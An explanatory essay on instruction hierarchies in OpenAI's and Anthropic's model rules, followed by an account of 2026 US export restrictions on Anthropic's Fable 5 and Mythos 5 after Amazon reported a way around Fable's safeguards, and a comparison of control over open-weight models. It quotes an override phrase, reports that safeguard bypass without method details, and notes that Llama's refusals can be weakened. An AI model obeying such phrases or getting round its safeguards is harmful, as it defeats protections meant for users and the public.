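OpenAI's Model Spec sorts instructions into five levels. Only OpenAI can set the rules at the top two, "root" and "system". The operator's instructions come next, then the user's. The lowest level contains defaults such as style, which the model may drop when the context suggests the user would prefer something else. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher level. Text in a web page or an uploaded file has no authority by default, so the model should not obey the words "ignore your instructions" on a page.

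Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets a looser order, in which Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a reasonable employer, and follow an odd instruction if the business could plausibly have a good reason for it. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets.

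Suppose a visitor asks the charity's chat service whether it is dangerous to take ketamine after drinking. The charity has told Claude that its visitors are adults who use drugs and need frank safety information, so Claude explains the danger without lecturing about the law. The visitor then asks a bank's chat service, which also runs on Claude, the same question. Claude declines to answer because the bank has limited the service to accounts and cards. Neither the operators nor the visitor have broken Anthropic's rules.

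The bank cannot remove every protection for users. Under the constitution, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot explain why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. If the visitor writes that a friend has taken both and stopped breathing, Claude should direct them to the emergency services, even in the bank's chat. An operator also may not have Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or use Claude against the interests of the people it is talking to.

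Claude cannot check whether the charity is genuine. Anyone with an account could write the same instructions, so Anthropic relies partly on the contract, in which operators accept responsibility for how people use their products. It also relies on classifiers, which an operator cannot turn off with an instruction. The verification programmes that Anthropic names in its policy would not help the charity, because they cover only cybersecurity and the life sciences.

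### The export restrictions of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, so Mythos would answer some questions that Fable refused.

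Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the company told Anthropic. Amazon sold Fable and had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of other companies' leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

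Anthropic and the government disagree about what happened on June 12. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that Amodei refused and that the government then acted reluctantly, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable.

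Jassy's call was probably not the only cause. The government had earlier approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to get Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that this damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable came out. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

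### Is using a model an export?

Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer in Seattle and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so Americans lost access too.

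Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The department can impose this requirement on a single company immediately by sending it a private "is informed" letter.

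Both grounds depend on treating access to a model as an export. A person who uses Fable sends a prompt and receives an answer but never receives the model's weights. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

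The government could reply that a model's answers can transfer its abilities, since rivals use them for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers one.

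Another problem with the second ground is that the regulation concerns particular countries, while the order covered foreigners from everywhere. Lawfare was more sympathetic and found "at least a facially plausible legal framework", unlike in the defence dispute. However, it published that assessment before the letter's legal grounds were public.

Two House Democrats and two House Republicans wrote to the department to ask whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the 2018 Act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that the kind of letter the department had sent does not need one. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. No court seems to have decided whether the order was lawful.

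### How the restrictions ended

On June 26 the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to named organisations and their foreign employees. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there.

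Anthropic made one technical change and several promises. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it trained a new classifier that, in more than 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Programmers who had never tried to get around the model's restrictions therefore got a more restrictive product, although their contract with Anthropic had not changed.

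In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to do so or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards.

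Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale would have helped in June, when the two sides disagreed mainly about the first of these. Anthropic's tests found that many weaker models could produce the results in Amazon's report. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who also thought the government's response was disproportionate.

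An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level Mythos had set. That is a reasonable ground for more caution, because a gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is more capable. But the argument needs evidence that the gap gave access to those greater capabilities, and Anthropic says it did not. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, the gap alone does not easily explain the order.

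Operators had no part in the dispute but had to deal with the result. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find every product that used either model, including those that switch automatically to the newest version. If the charity had built its chat service on Fable and had not arranged for an older model to take over, its visitors would have lost the service on a Friday night.

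Other developers were also affected. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to partners whose names it had shared with the government. A presidential order of June 2 had set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to share models with officials up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company take part, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not. The arrangement is therefore not fully voluntary, because a company that declines risks a letter like Anthropic's.

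### Models that anyone can run

The charity could avoid most of these companies by downloading an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama. Amazon also offers Llama on Bedrock, so the same model can come with very different controls.

| | Claude through Bedrock | Llama through Bedrock | Llama on the charity's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose list of forbidden uses applies | Anthropic's and Amazon's | Meta's and Amazon's | Meta's |
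| Who can retrain the model that is running | Anthropic | Amazon, or the charity where Amazon allows it | The charity |
| Who decides on filters | Anthropic, Amazon and the charity | Amazon and the charity | The charity |
| Who can cut off access | Anthropic and Amazon | Amazon | Nobody outside the charity |

Meta's licence still forbids certain uses of every version of the model. The policy for Llama 2 listed illegal drugs among dangerous uses, alongside "heavy machinery", so on a broad reading it forbade the charity's chat service. But Meta cannot see the conversations on the charity's computers, and a court might not enforce the licence. In practice, the charity would decide for itself whether its advice was acceptable.

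The charity would also have to do the work that Anthropic and Amazon otherwise do. It could weaken the refusals that Meta trained into Llama if they got in the way of honest advice. It could write its own policy and apply it with a model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which uses whatever rules its user supplies. It would then have to decide how many harmless questions it was willing to block, and test the service before someone relied on it in an emergency. A drug dealer could download the same model, weaken the same refusals and leave out the filter.

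Control depends on who runs the computers as well as who holds a copy of the weights. If the charity rented servers from Amazon and installed Llama on them, Amazon's general rules would apply again, and Amazon could close the account. But misuse would be harder for Amazon to detect than on Bedrock, where it runs the model itself.

A government has the same difficulty. One of the models that matched Fable's results in Anthropic's tests was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has published the weights of other Kimi models. US export regulations generally exempt software already widely available to the public, and an order to a developer cannot affect copies on other people's computers. The Commerce Department could make Fable unavailable in an evening because Anthropic and its cloud partners ran every copy that customers used.
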